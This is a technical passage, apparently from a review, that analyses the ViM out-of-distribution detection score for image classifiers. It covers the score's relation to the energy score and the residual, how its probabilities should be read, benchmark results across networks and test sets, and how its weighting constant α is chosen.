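Setting α to zero removes the residual from the difference and leaves −LSE, so ViM becomes exactly the energy score. The probability p is then 1 / (1 + S), because a virtual logit of zero contributes exp(0) = 1 to the softmax.

At the other extreme, dividing the difference by α keeps the order of the images, since α is positive, and gives

r − LSE / α

As α grows, the second term shrinks toward zero. For any finite set of images, once α is large enough, the residual determines the ranking and the log-sum-exp only breaks ties. The probabilities also become useless, because p approaches 1 for every image with a residual above zero, whether or not the image is familiar.

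In the four-input example, (7, 0, 1.5) ranks above the ID input when α exceeds about 1.0, and (2, 2, 0.4) does when α is below about 33. Any value between these gives the same two successes as α = 12, so α does not need to be chosen precisely here. No positive α ranks (6, 1, 0.3) above the ID input. The same is true of any OOD input with a smaller residual and an equal or higher log-sum-exp than the ID input it is compared with.

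### What the probability means

Although p comes from a softmax, it is not the probability that an image is OOD. If p were a calibrated probability, about 80% of images with p = 0.8 would be OOD, and the typical ID input in the example, with p = 0.498, would be about as likely to be OOD as ID.

Values near one half for familiar images follow from the way ViM sets α. Over the images used for fitting, the mean of αr equals the mean of the largest logit. The mean log-odds are therefore the mean of max_i l_i − LSE, and that difference is the logarithm of an image's maximum softmax probability. So, exactly,

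mean log-odds = mean of ln(max_i p_i)

where p_i is the ordinary softmax probability of class i, without the extra class. If the network gave every training image a confidence of 0.8, the mean log-odds would be ln 0.8, or −0.22, which corresponds to p = 0.44. As the confidence approaches 1, the mean log-odds approach zero and the corresponding p approaches one half. The more certain a network is about its training images, the closer their average score comes to an apparent coin toss.

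Flagging every image with p above one half would be a poor rule because many ordinary images have residuals a little above average. In the example, raising the ID input's residual from 0.50 to 0.51 lifts p from 0.498 to 0.53, which would trigger a false alarm.

The formula also lacks information needed for a calibrated probability. It does not account for how common OOD images are where the classifier is used, and α is computed without OOD images. Good benchmark results do not provide this information, because AUROC and FPR95 depend only on the order of the scores. Turning the log-odds into a calibrated probability would require labelled OOD examples and an estimate of how often such inputs occur.

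Wang and colleagues instead choose the threshold from ID data, so that a stated share of validation images, typically 95%, is accepted as ID. With 1,000 ID images, one can sort the scores from low to high and use the 950th as the threshold. These images should not have been used in training or fitting. The network has adapted to its training images, and ViM fits R and α to a sample of them, so their scores may be lower than those of new images of the same kind. Wang and colleagues also point out that, when comparing methods, choosing a method's settings on the same ID images later used to evaluate it can make its results look better than they are.

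A threshold that accepts 95% of ID images controls only the share of ID images that the detector rejects. Suppose 100 of 10,000 incoming images are OOD. The detector then wrongly flags 495 of the 9,900 ID images. Even if it also catches 80 of the 100 OOD images, only 80 of the 575 images it flags, about 14%, are OOD.

The ID images must also resemble the images the classifier will be used on. Lee and colleagues applied 15 kinds of corruption, including blur, noise and snow, to both ID and OOD images for an ImageNet classifier. The AUROC of methods that rely on training statistics, a group in which they include ViM, fell to about 50%. Choosing a new threshold on corrupted ID images would restore the intended acceptance rate, but it would not make the scores better at separating ID from OOD images.

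### Which subspace ViM uses

ViM projects features onto the orthogonal complement of the principal subspace, which comes from the training features. Several later papers say that it projects them onto the classifier's null space, the mistake already noted in *CORE*. In *NECO*, Ben Ammar, Belkhir and colleagues (2023) write the ViM score as the length of the feature's component in the null space of the last layer, leaving out the logits and the scaling constant. They also say that ViM finds this null space by principal component analysis of the features, but that procedure gives the complement of the principal subspace.

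Lee and colleagues likewise write that ViM uses a null space, and they give its dimension as 1,000 for features with at least 1,500 dimensions. In ViM, 1,000 is the dimension of the principal subspace. Lee and colleagues' main ImageNet network, RegNetY-16GF, has features with 3,024 dimensions, so the residual space under ViM's settings has 2,024. The null space also has 2,024 dimensions if W has rank 1,000, so 1,000 is wrong for both spaces.

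Some of the confusion may come from the ViM paper, which introduces the null space and the principal subspace side by side as two ways to find what the logits miss. The paper uses the null space for the NuSA score and the principal subspace for the residual score, and builds ViM only on the residual. The names in pytorch-ood can also mislead. A comment calls the residual directions the "null subspace", while the variable that holds them is named `principal_subspace`, but the code correctly selects the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues. Zöngür and colleagues avoid the problem by describing methods of this kind as a reconstruction error combined with the energy.

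Using the null space by mistake would not change the results in the four-input example, because the third axis there is both the null space and the residual direction. The mistake would show up in the earlier example with weights (1, 1, 0) and (−1, 1, 0), where the ordinary feature (4, 0, 3) would get a large virtual logit and the unusual feature (4, 3, 0) would get a virtual logit of zero, the reverse of what ViM does.

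A program written from the incorrect description would fail for ViT-B/16. If W has full rank, every null-space component has length zero, so α has a zero denominator and is undefined.

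## How ViM compares with the residual and the energy score alone

ViM ranks images by the scaled residual minus the log-sum-exp, so it should be compared with two simpler scores, the residual norm alone and the energy score alone. If ViM doesn't beat both on the same network and images, a user could drop one term and do just as well.

Wang and colleagues tested ViM, the residual alone and Energy alone in 2022, but most later papers list only ViM and Energy. ViM combines the residual with the energy score, so a test where it does worse than Energy is enough to show that it doesn't beat both. When ViM does better than Energy, the residual alone might have done as well as ViM.

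### Six networks in 2022

Wang and colleagues tested six published classifiers without retraining them. They used the ImageNet-1K validation images as ID data and OpenImage-O, ImageNet-O, iNaturalist and Textures as OOD data. They removed four Textures categories that overlap with ImageNet classes, such as "bubbly", which overlaps with "bubble".

BiT, RepVGG and ResNet-50d (a modified ResNet-50) are convolutional networks, and ViT-B/16, Swin and DeiT are transformers. ViT-B/16 and Swin were pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a larger dataset with 21,843 classes. The other four were trained only on ImageNet-1K. The table gives the average AUROC over the four OOD sets, in percent.

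| Network | Residual | Energy | ViM | ViM's lead over the better part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT | 84.14 | 78.48 | 90.91 | 6.77 |
| RepVGG | 84.19 | 76.36 | 87.81 | 3.62 |
| ResNet-50d | 87.01 | 71.08 | 89.22 | 2.21 |
| ViT-B/16 | 92.93 | 94.90 | 96.23 | 1.33 |
| Swin | 92.88 | 87.77 | 94.11 | 1.23 |
| DeiT | 84.15 | 72.80 | 85.25 | 1.10 |

ViM has the highest average on every network, with larger leads on the convolutional ones. A small lead can still matter when scores are close to 100%. On ViT-B/16, ViM leads Energy by 1.33 points, which is about a quarter of the gap between Energy and 100%. On DeiT, it leads Residual by 1.10 points, which is only 7% of Residual's gap.

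On BiT, Energy does better than Residual on OpenImage-O and iNaturalist, while Residual does better on Textures and ImageNet-O. This difference alone could give their sum a higher average than either score. But ViM also averages 3.8 points more than the 87.12% from picking the better score for each dataset, so combining them on BiT does more than compensate for each score's weaker datasets.

ViM has a higher AUROC than both the residual and the energy score alone in 23 of the 24 pairs of network and dataset. The exception is ResNet-50d on ImageNet-O, where ViM gets 81.02% and Residual gets 81.15%, a negligible gap with 2,000 OOD images. This count uses 75.30% for ViM with DeiT on ImageNet-O. The paper lists 95.30%, which is treated here as a misprint because only 75.30% is consistent with the paper's average for DeiT.

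Measured by FPR95, ViM beats both the residual and the energy score in 20 of the 24 pairs. Three of the four exceptions are on ImageNet-O. With Swin, for example, ViM accepts 59.20% of the ImageNet-O images and Energy accepts 45.70%, even though ViM's AUROC is 6.5 points higher. Later tests also show this conflict between FPR95 and AUROC.

### The weak result on iNaturalist

With BiT on iNaturalist, ViM reached an AUROC of 89.30%, higher than the residual or the energy score alone but only third among nine detectors. Wang and colleagues suspect that the residual added little there, since iNaturalist has the smallest mean residual norm of the four datasets.

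Their results only partly support this. Going from Energy to ViM raised AUROC by 4.8 points on iNaturalist, 6.8 on OpenImage-O, 17.8 on Textures and 20.3 on ImageNet-O. iNaturalist has both the smallest mean norm and the smallest gain, but ImageNet-O has almost the same mean norm as OpenImage-O and about three times the gain.

Energy's results account for much of that difference. Energy gets 84.77% on OpenImage-O but 63.59% on ImageNet-O, a set of out-of-distribution images that a ResNet-50 classifies with high softmax confidence. The gain from the residual therefore depends on both how badly Energy does and how large the residuals are. iNaturalist is also not always hard for ViM, which reached 99.41% there with ViT-B/16, its best result on that network.

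### Retests on ResNet-50

*Revisit PCA-based technique for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compares ViM with Energy on four OOD sets, using a publicly released ResNet-50. *CORE* (Yang and colleagues, 2026) includes the same four sets and also uses a released ResNet-50. The table shows AUROC in percent.

| OOD set | Energy, Guan and colleagues | ViM, Guan and colleagues | Energy, *CORE* | ViM, *CORE* |
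|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 85.99 | 96.74 | 84.9 | 96.9 |
| iNaturalist | 89.95 | 87.13 | 91.3 | 86.5 |
| SUN | 85.89 | 81.67 | 84.9 | 78.4 |
| Places | 82.86 | 77.80 | 82.1 | 76.2 |

Both teams found that ViM gained more than 10 points on Textures and lost points on each of the other three sets. In the 2023 test the gain and the losses nearly cancelled, leaving ViM with an average of 85.83% against 86.17% for Energy. Its average FPR95 was also worse, at 61.81% against 58.41%. On this network, ViM does not reliably outperform the residual and energy scores it combines. Guan and colleagues attribute the trouble with residuals to feature length, since familiar images tend to have longer feature vectors, which make their residuals larger than direction alone would.

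These results differ greatly from the 2022 results for ResNet-50d, mostly because Energy scored higher. On iNaturalist, Energy got 80.50% with ResNet-50d and 90% to 91% with the later networks, which left less for the residual to correct. ViM changed less, from 89.26% with ResNet-50d to about 87% in both later tests.

It is not clear why Energy did so much worse on ResNet-50d. The network has a modified design, and its training recipe may also have hurt the logits. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier note that in Krumpl and colleagues' tests of differently trained ResNet-50s, mean AUROC fell slightly for recipes that raise accuracy through strong regularization, such as blending pairs of training images. No experiment here isolates the recipe's effect on ViM's lead over Energy.

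### The choice of test sets

*CORE* covers eight OOD sets for ImageNet: the four that Wang and colleagues used, plus SUN, Places, SSB-hard and NINCO. SSB-hard has 1,000 classes chosen by their distance from the ImageNet classes in WordNet, a database that links word meanings in a tree. NINCO, short for "No ImageNet Class Objects", comes from Bitterwolf and colleagues, who inspected each of its 5,879 images to make sure it contained no ImageNet object.

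Bitterwolf and colleagues also inspected 400 random images from each of several older sets. The second column below gives the share in which they found an ImageNet object, excluding unclear cases. The other columns give ViM's AUROC minus Energy's in *CORE*, in percentage points.

| OOD set | Images with ImageNet objects | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% | +16.4 | +5.6 | +10.6 |
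| Textures | 25.6% | +12.0 | +0.1 | +8.4 |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 0.0 | +6.7 | +5.0 |
| iNaturalist | 2.5% | −4.8 | +4.4 | +3.9 |
| NINCO | None, by construction | −1.0 | −3.3 | +3.7 |
| SUN | No figure | −6.5 | −10.9 | +5.3 |
| Places | 59.5% | −5.9 | −9.1 | +7.3 |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% | −7.2 | −9.0 | +0.2 |

On the test sets from 2022, in the top four rows, ViM leads Energy by an average of 5.9 points on ResNet-50, 4.2 on ViT-B/16 and 7.0 on Swin-B. On the bottom four, it trails by an average of about 5 points on ResNet-50 and 8 on ViT-B/16, and leads by 4 on Swin-B. Whether adding the residual appears to help on ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 therefore depends on the choice of test sets.

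On ResNet-50, adding the residual helps a great deal on some sets and hurts a great deal on others. These effects nearly cancel in the average over all eight sets, which is 82.4% for ViM and 82.0% for Energy. ViM's average is lower than Energy's on ViT-B/16 (77.4% against 79.3%) and higher on Swin-B (89.6% against 84.0%).

Wang and colleagues left out SUN and Places because they judged that many of the images could not be told apart from ID images. They also warned that a test set with one central topic, such as Textures, is easy to "hack". In their BiT experiment, the best of nine detectors beat the average detector by 10.5 points on Textures and 14.4 on ImageNet-O, but by only about 6 on the other two sets. With ResNet-50 in *CORE*, all of ViM's gains come from Textures and ImageNet-O. On OpenImage-O, which Wang and colleagues built to avoid the problem of a single central topic, ViM and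 Energy tie at 88.3%.

A shortage of fitting data does not explain the losses. Yang and colleagues fitted ViM for ImageNet with about 1% of the training set, roughly 13 images per class. When they used the full set, ViM's average AUROC rose by only 0.6 to 0.8 points. On ViT-B/16 it reached 78.1%, still below Energy.

### ImageNet objects among the OOD images

Some of ViM's largest losses are on test sets with many mislabelled images, which might explain part of those losses. If a test set labels a photograph of an ImageNet object as OOD, a detector that correctly accepts it is counted as wrong. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed such images from their Places sample, the FPR95 of a vision transformer fell by 19.6 points with maximum softmax probability and by 26.3 with the Mahalanobis score, so the mislabelled images had hidden part of the difference between the two detectors.

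A simple model shows what noise of this kind can do. Suppose that a share c of the "OOD" images get the same scores as ordinary ID images, so that a detector's AUROC on them is 50%. If A is its AUROC on the images that really are OOD, the test reports

(1 − c)A + 0.5c

The difference between two detectors is then multiplied by 1 − c, so it shrinks but keeps its sign. With c = 0.595, as on Places, ViM's reported deficit of 5.9 points on ResNet-50 would mean a true deficit of about 15 points. The noise could create the deficit only if ViM scored the mislabelled images as more familiar, relative to ordinary ID images, than Energy does. This could happen, particularly where the ImageNet object is small or in the background, but showing it would require comparing ViM and Energy on cleaned Places images.

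Results on the cleaner sets suggest that label noise is at most part of the explanation. On iNaturalist, where only 2.5% of the inspected images contained an ImageNet object, ViM still did worse than Energy in both ResNet-50 tests. In *CORE*, ViM's deficits are much smaller on NINCO than on SSB-hard, though the two sets also differ in content.

Bitterwolf and colleagues ran a much broader comparison on NINCO, with 26 ImageNet networks. They computed AUROC and FPR95 separately for each of NINCO's 64 classes and averaged the results. ViM beat Energy on 24 networks by AUROC and on 19 by FPR95. Their eleven detectors did not include the residual alone, so these results show only that adding the residual to Energy usually helps.

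Energy was also a weak baseline in many of these tests. Its FPR95 was worse than that of maximum softmax probability on 11 of the 12 networks trained on ImageNet-1K alone. Where ViM beat Energy on these networks, it may only have made up for Energy's poor performance. With an EfficientNet-B0, for instance, FPR95 was 79.6% for Energy, 75.2% for ViM and 72.0% for maximum softmax probability.

For one strong vision transformer, ViM was the best detector on the older test sets but fell behind the Mahalanobis score on NINCO, whose data is cleaner. Its FPR95 on NINCO was 32.6%, compared with 27.5% for the Mahalanobis score and 36.9% for Energy. Cleaning alone may not explain the change in rank, since Bitterwolf and colleagues also chose NINCO's classes to be challenging.

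The same paper reports that ViM accepts some simple synthetic images that any good detector should reject, a failure that photographs would not reveal. Each of its 17 "unit tests" consists of such images, and a detector fails a test if it accepts more than 10% of them. ViM failed several tests on at least 21 of the 26 networks. On a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K, it accepted every plain white image and 46% of the grey ones. A camera fault could produce images like these. Maximum softmax probability accepted none of them on the same network, so the logits contained enough evidence to reject them.

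### Pretraining and checkpoints

Seven architectures in the NINCO tests appear both with and without ImageNet-21K pretraining, which allows a rough check of whether pretraining helps ViM. ViM's FPR95 is lower with pretraining in all seven pairs. For BiT it falls from 73.5% to 40.7%, and for a ViT-B from 69.4% to 32.6%.

However, pretraining does not reliably widen ViM's advantage over Energy, because Energy improves too. Measured by FPR95, the advantage grew for BiT and the ViT-B and shrank for the other five. ViM went from slightly worse than Energy to 4.3 points better on the ViT-B, but from 5.7 points better to 14.8 points worse on Swin V2. The networks in a pair can differ in other parts of their training, so even these comparisons do not isolate the effect of pretraining.

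The type of pretraining may also matter. ViM's worst loss to Energy in the comparison was on an EfficientNet-B7 trained on JFT, a collection of about 300 million images, where ViM's FPR95 was 89.2% and Energy's was 61.5%. ViM mostly beat Energy on four vision transformers with CLIP pretraining, which matches images to text. Its AUROC was higher on all four, and its FPR95 was lower on three.

Two networks with the same name can also behave very differently. Energy's AUROC on OpenImage-O was 97.11% for the ViT-B/16 in the ViM paper and 81.2% for the one in *CORE*. ViM's AUROC also fell, from 97.61% to 87.9%. Differences in weights or image preparation could cause a gap this large. The large loss to Energy in *CORE* is therefore stronger evidence about one checkpoint than about vision transformers in general.

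For Swin, by contrast, the networks appear to match and the findings are similar. On the four test sets the two papers share, Energy's AUROC in *CORE* is within one point of its 2022 value, and ViM's advantage over Energy is 6.3 points in 2022 and 7.0 in 2026.

### When AUROC rises but more OOD images pass

*CORE* reports that, with Swin-B, ViM has a higher AUROC than Energy on all eight OOD sets. However, ViM's average FPR95 is worse, at 47.2% compared with 44.8% for Energy, and its FPR95 is worse on SSB-hard, NINCO, Places and SUN. With ViT-B/16, ViM has a worse FPR95 than Energy on all eight sets, including the four where its AUROC is higher.

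On the Swin-B averages, ViM's gain in AUROC over Energy comes from the OOD images that the detector accepts at the FPR95 threshold. Under ViM, these images look less familiar than about 81% of ID images on average, compared with about 67% under Energy. These figures follow from the definition of AUROC, which is the average, over OOD images, of the share of ID images that look more familiar. That share is at least 95% for each rejected OOD image, so subtracting the rejected images' contribution leaves that of the accepted ones.

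The residual thus moves many OOD images away from the most familiar end of the ranking but not past the threshold, so a detector using that threshold still accepts them. A stricter threshold, which would reject more ID images, could catch some of them.

One possible cause is a minority of ID images with very large residuals, which raise the FPR95 threshold. Shin and Kim report heavy-tailed residuals in Swin-B, which is consistent with this explanation, but they report nearly normal residuals in ViT-B/16. The conflict between the two measures in *CORE* is even worse for ViT-B/16, so heavy tails are unlikely to be the full explanation.

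### Near and far OOD

If OOD images closely resemble the training classes, their features may stay inside the principal subspace, and the residual may add more noise than evidence. Tests on small images fit this idea. Yang and colleagues used CIFAR-100 as ID data with a ResNet-18 and a WideResNet, a network with fewer but wider layers. On the ResNet-18, ViM and Energy had the same average AUROC, 80.3%, but their results on individual datasets were very different.

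| OOD set for CIFAR-100 | Near or far | ResNet-18, ViM minus Energy | WideResNet, ViM minus Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | −7.2 | −6.4 |
| Tiny ImageNet | Near | −4.1 | −2.4 |
| Places365 | Far | −3.2 | −4.7 |
| SVHN | Far | +1.3 | +6.2 |
| MNIST | Far | +2.8 | −2.9 |
| Textures | Far | +6.9 | +12.3 |

ViM loses on both near sets with both networks. It also gains on two more far sets, LSUN and iSUN, both made up of scenes. Places365 also contains scenes, but ViM loses there, so distance from the training classes is only a rough guide to whether ViM helps. The subspace dimension could also affect these results. ViM's published setting for small feature vectors, D = 512, would leave no residual in a ResNet-18 with 512-dimensional features, so any test on this network must use another value.

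The split into near and far works less well for ImageNet. On ResNet-50, ViM beats Energy by an average of 2.7 points on the near sets and trails it by 1.0 on the far sets, the opposite of what one would expect. ViM leads on the near sets only because they include ImageNet-O; without it, ViM trails by 4.1 points. ViM also loses on SUN and Places, which *CORE* counts as far, although many of their images closely resemble ID images.

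Training may affect how far OOD features leave the subspace. Ben Ammar and colleagues tracked a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer as they trained on CIFAR-10, and found that the mean feature of the OOD images became closer to perpendicular to the mean features of the ID classes. This could make residuals more useful in networks trained for longer. But the consequence for ViM is a conjecture, because the mean OOD feature can be perpendicular to the class means even if the features of individual images are not.

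Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared 22 scores in the broadest test that includes ViM, the residual and the energy score. The test covered VGG-13 networks trained in three ways and fine-tuned vision transformers, with five training runs per combination. The ID datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 with 20 broader classes, and Tiny ImageNet. For each setting, they identified the scores that a statistical test could not distinguish from the best one.

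Their main measure, AUGRC, is the average share of all test images that are both accepted and wrong, taken over every possible threshold. For the OOD tests they kept only ID images that the network classified correctly, so the wrong images are exactly the OOD ones. If these make up a share q of the test images,

AUGRC = q(1 − q)(1 − AUROC) + q²/2

For a fixed set of images, AUGRC therefore falls as AUROC rises, and the two measures put the scores in the same order.

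On VGG-13, Energy was among the most frequent members of the best groups under all three training methods, mainly for near and middle-distance OOD images, but ViM was not. The residual alone was in some of the best groups for far OOD images, mostly under Deep Gamblers, a training method that rewards the network for abstaining. For most of these networks, adding the residual to Energy had no visible advantage.

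On the fine-tuned transformers, ViM was in some of the best groups for near OOD images, and both ViM and the residual alone were in some for far ones. With CIFAR-100 as the ID set, the best group for far OOD images contained only these two scores and not energy. This suggests that the residual accounted for nearly all of ViM's performance and that the logits added nothing the test could detect. When the paper merged the middle-distance and far images, the best group grew to eight scores, so this finding depends on how one sorts the OOD sets.

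Correcting for the number of comparisons can add scores to a best group but cannot remove any. Energy's absence from a best group is therefore weaker evidence than the tie between ViM and the residual.

The VGG-13 comparison also does not always use the same network for all three scores. For each score, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier used ID validation data to choose between networks trained with and without dropout, which switches off random units during training. For CIFAR-10 with Deep Gamblers, they used a network trained with dropout for Energy and the residual, and one trained without it for ViM.

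## The constant that weighs the residual against the logits

Whether the residual improves on the energy score depends partly on its weight, which in ViM's log-odds, αr − LSE, is the matching constant α. ViM computes α from two averages over training images, one of which depends on the overall level of the logits. The classifier's probabilities do not determine that level.

### Why the residual needs a weight

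A raw residual norm does not work as an extra logit because its scale is arbitrary. Doubling every feature and halving every entry of W leaves all the logits unchanged but doubles every residual norm. With the raw norm in the softmax, these two equivalent classifiers could rank images differently.

Dividing by the mean residual removes this problem. If M is the mean maximum logit and r̄ the mean residual norm over the training images, the virtual logit is

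αr = M × (r / r̄)

Doubling the features doubles both r and r̄, so the ratio r/r̄ stays the same. An image with an average residual gets a virtual logit of M, and one with twice the average residual gets 2M.

M, the average largest logit, then determines how much the residual counts relative to the logits. Raising an image's residual by 10% of the average residual has the same effect on the log-odds as lowering all its logits by M/10, which is 0.6 if M is 6 and 2 if M is 20.

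Wang and colleagues explain this choice by suggesting that the features and the logits should have equal importance, since nobody knows in advance what the OOD data will look like. This supports some kind of equality but doesn't determine which quantities should be equal, and ViM makes the means equal.

### Multiplying α by a factor

Wang and colleagues tested their choice of α on BiT and ViT-B/16 by multiplying it by different factors. Larger factors give the residual more weight relative to the logits. They report that it is easy to tune the factor to improve detection on some types of OOD data but hard to improve it on all types at once, and that leaving α unchanged worked best overall.

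The main comparison already implied that the best factor for each OOD set lies between zero (the energy score) and a very large value (the residual score), because ViM had a higher AUROC than both scores on all four sets with both networks. The test also shows that the best factor overall is near 1.

The test cannot show that the formula for α is right in general, because any rule that gave similar values on these two networks would have done just as well. Later results also show that a factor of 1 can be far from best. With the ResNet-50 that Yang and colleagues tested in *CORE*, a factor of zero would have been better on five of the eight OOD sets but much worse on Textures and ImageNet-O, so no single factor suits all eight. Zöngür and colleagues describe a similar conflict between near-OOD and far-OOD detection for the weight in their own score.

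### Equal means do not give equal influence

How much each part of the score affects the ranking depends on how much that part varies between images. If every image had nearly the same residual norm, the virtual logit would be nearly constant and would hardly affect the ranking, however large its mean.

A common way to give two scores equal influence is to standardise them, which means subtracting each score's ID mean and dividing by its ID standard deviation. Write s_r and s_L for the standard deviations of the residual norm and the log-sum-exp, and m_L for the mean log-sum-exp. The standardised OOD score is

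(r − r̄) / s_r − (LSE − m_L) / s_L

Multiplying by s_L and dropping the constants leaves the order of the images unchanged and gives

(s_L / s_r) r − LSE

This has the same form as ViM's log-odds, with s_L / s_r in place of α. Dividing α by this weight gives

α / (s_L / s_r) = (s_r / r̄) / (s_L / M)

The two weights agree only if the residual's standard deviation divided by r̄ equals the log-sum-exp's standard deviation divided by M, which ViM does not ensure.

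The small classifier from the four-input example has M = 6 and r̄ = 0.5, so α is 12. Suppose its log-sum-exp has a standard deviation of 1. The table shows two possible spreads for the residual.

| Standard deviation of r | α | Standard deviation of αr | Standardised weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 12 | 3 | 4 |
| 0.05 | 12 | 0.6 | 20 |

ViM uses the same weight in both cases. In the first, the virtual logit varies three times as much as the log-sum-exp and dominates the ranking. In the second, it varies less than the log-sum-exp and has less influence on the ranking.

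The choice of α can change which of two images looks less familiar. With α = 12, the feature (2, 2, 0.4) has log-odds of 2.1 and (6, 1, 0.9) has 4.8, so the second image looks less familiar. With α = 4, the log-odds are −1.1 and −2.4, so the first does.

A few ID images with very large residuals can raise the standard deviation s_r and so lower the residual's weight for every image. This could matter for convolutional networks and Swin-B, whose residuals have heavy tails. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) describes an alternative that converts each score's rank among ID samples to the matching value of a normal distribution. This handles skewed scores better, but if the ranks come from a finite sample, all images with residuals above the largest ID value get the same converted value.

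### What the best weight depends on

A simple model shows when equal weights are a good choice. Suppose that the residual and the log-sum-exp are normally distributed and uncorrelated, with the same spread for ID and OOD images. Suppose also that the average OOD image has a residual d_r standard deviations higher than the average ID image and a log-sum-exp d_L standard deviations lower. The best weights on the two standardised parts are then in the ratio d_r to d_L, and the best sum has

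AUROC = Φ(√(d_r² + d_L²) / √2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. A single part has an AUROC of Φ(d / √2), with its own d.

The best weight therefore depends on the OOD images, which affect d_r and d_L. Equal standardised weights are best only if the residual and the logits separate the images equally well. If one part's separation is less than about 41% of the other's, an equally weighted sum does worse than the stronger part alone. So a combined score can do worse than Energy even when the residual contains some useful evidence.

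The AUROC of each part gives its d, so the model also predicts how well the best-weighted sum should perform. The table shows this calculation for Wang and colleagues' BiT results, with AUROC in percent.

| OOD set | Energy | Residual | Best sum in the model | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenImage-O | 84.8 | 80.6 | 91.0 | 91.5 |
| Textures | 81.1 | 97.7 | 98.5 | 98.9 |
| iNaturalist | 84.5 | 76.8 | 89.4 | 89.3 |
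| ImageNet-O | 63.6 | 81.6 | 83.2 | 83.9 |

ViM is within 0.7 points of the prediction on every set. To the extent that the model holds, replacing α with a better weight would have helped little on this network, which is consistent with the perturbation test.

On ViT-B/16, ViM scores 0.5 to 3.6 points below the model's best sum. The residual may repeat some of the evidence in the log-sum-exp. This overlap is a more likely cause than a poor weight, because other weights did no better overall in the perturbation test. It would not be surprising in a network whose logits determine the residual exactly.

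### The same probabilities, a different α

Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax probabilities. It also doesn't change ViM's ranking if α stays fixed, but refitting ViM to the shifted network gives a different α, which can change the ranking. This is derived from the formulas, not from an experiment.

Adding 10 to both logits of the small classifier, by setting both biases to 10, moves the origin o from (0, 0, 0) to (−10, −10, 0). Assume that the third coordinates of the training features are symmetric about zero for any values of the first two, and that the features vary more in every direction within the plane of the first two axes than along the third. The principal subspace is then still that plane, and every residual norm stays the same. The mean maximum logit rises from 6 to 16, so α rises from 12 to 16/0.5 = 32.

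| Feature | Log-odds before | Log-odds after adding 10 |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2, 0.4) | 4.8 − 2.7 = 2.1 | 12.8 − 12.7 = 0.1 |
| (6, 1, 0.6) | 7.2 − 6.0 = 1.2 | 19.2 − 16.0 = 3.2 |

The order reverses, although the classifier gives both images exactly the same probabilities as before. In general, adding c to every logit and refitting α changes an image's log-odds by

c × (r / r̄ − 1)

A positive c therefore raises the log-odds of images with above-average residuals and lowers the log-odds of the rest. In this example, c = 2.3 is enough to reverse the order.

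As the shift c grows, ViM's ranking approaches that of the residual alone. At c = −6, the mean maximum logit is zero, so α is zero and ViM becomes the energy score. Below c = −6, α is negative, and a large residual counts as evidence that an image is familiar. The pytorch-ood implementation computes α without checking its sign.

The standardised weight does not have this problem. A constant shift moves every log-sum-exp by the same amount, so s_L stays the same, and so does the ranking if the residuals do not change.

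### What fixes the level of the logits in training

*Neural Mechanics* (Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2020) explains what happens to this shift during training. Adding the same amount to all C weights that connect one number in the feature to the classes, or to all C biases, does not change the softmax output. The training loss therefore does not push the sum of those weights or the sum of the biases up or down, and under plain gradient descent each sum keeps its initial value.

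Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, makes these sums decay exponentially toward zero. Kunin and colleagues confirmed this on a VGG-16 trained on Tiny ImageNet, where the measured sums followed the predicted curves. Once all the sums are zero, the logits of every image average zero across the classes. M then measures how far an image's largest logit lies above its average logit.

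The decay can be slow, because each step multiplies a sum by 1 − (learning rate × weight decay). Over the VGG-16's 100 epochs, about 39,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.1, a weight decay of 0.0001 would leave 68% of the initial sum, while 0.005 would leave almost none. Optimisers such as Adam rescale each weight's gradient separately, so their updates can also change the sums. The level of the logits therefore depends on the initial weights and the training recipe. Averaging a network's logits across classes shows whether they are centred on zero.

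One remedy is to subtract each image's mean logit from all its logits before fitting and scoring. Then neither α nor the log-sum-exp depends on any common shift, even one that varies between images. However, this can also change the energy score, and the effect depends on what is subtracted. Subtracting each image's largest logit instead would turn the energy into the log of the softmax confidence, as Liu and colleagues show. The most confident predictions would then get the highest OOD scores.

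Other work deals with shifts in the energy score itself. *TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) subtracts each class's mean logit over ID validation images before computing the energy. This is meant to remove persistent differences between classes, but it also cancels any constant shift in the logits. For networks that classify the nodes of a graph, *Bounded and Uniform Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection for Graphs* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2024) adds a training penalty that keeps the sum of the logits similar across nodes.

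### Other rules for combining the two parts

The table compares four kinds of rule. The last two columns show whether a rule gives the same ranking after each change to the network, assuming the change in the logits does not affect the residuals.

| Rule | Weight on the residual | Data needed | Same ranking if features double and W halves | Same ranking if every logit rises by c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
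| Matched means (ViM) | M / r̄ | Training images | Yes | No |
| Standardised sum | s_L / s_r | ID images | Yes | Yes |
| Product | None | None for the weight | Yes | No |
| Tuned weight | Value that does best in validation | ID and OOD examples | Only after retuning | Yes |

Gursoy and Mansard say the standard way to combine post-hoc scores is to standardise them on ID data and average them. *CORE* standardises the energy and a measure of the residual's direction, then adds them. In Yang and colleagues' tests, this sum had an average AUROC of 84.9%, compared with 82.7% for taking the maximum of the two.

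*Modality-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection for Multi-Modal Action Recognition* (Doorenbos, Vu and colleagues, 2026) matches both the mean and standard deviation of ViM's virtual logit to those of the largest real logit. With a single virtual logit, matching the mean only adds a constant, so the ranking is the same as with a weight equal to the ratio of standard deviations. The paper's detector has two virtual logits, each multiplied by an extra strength factor. If these factors differ, adding a constant to the real logits shifts the two virtual logits by different amounts, so the ranking again depends on the level of the logits.

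Standardising the scores makes a weight easier to interpret but does not determine the best one. Shin and Kim (2026), in *Don't Replace, Complement*, add a new signal to existing detectors with a fixed weight of 0.5. The signal measures how unusual a feature is within a small subspace for its predicted class. Both scores are in units of ID standard deviations, so the existing detector counts twice as much.

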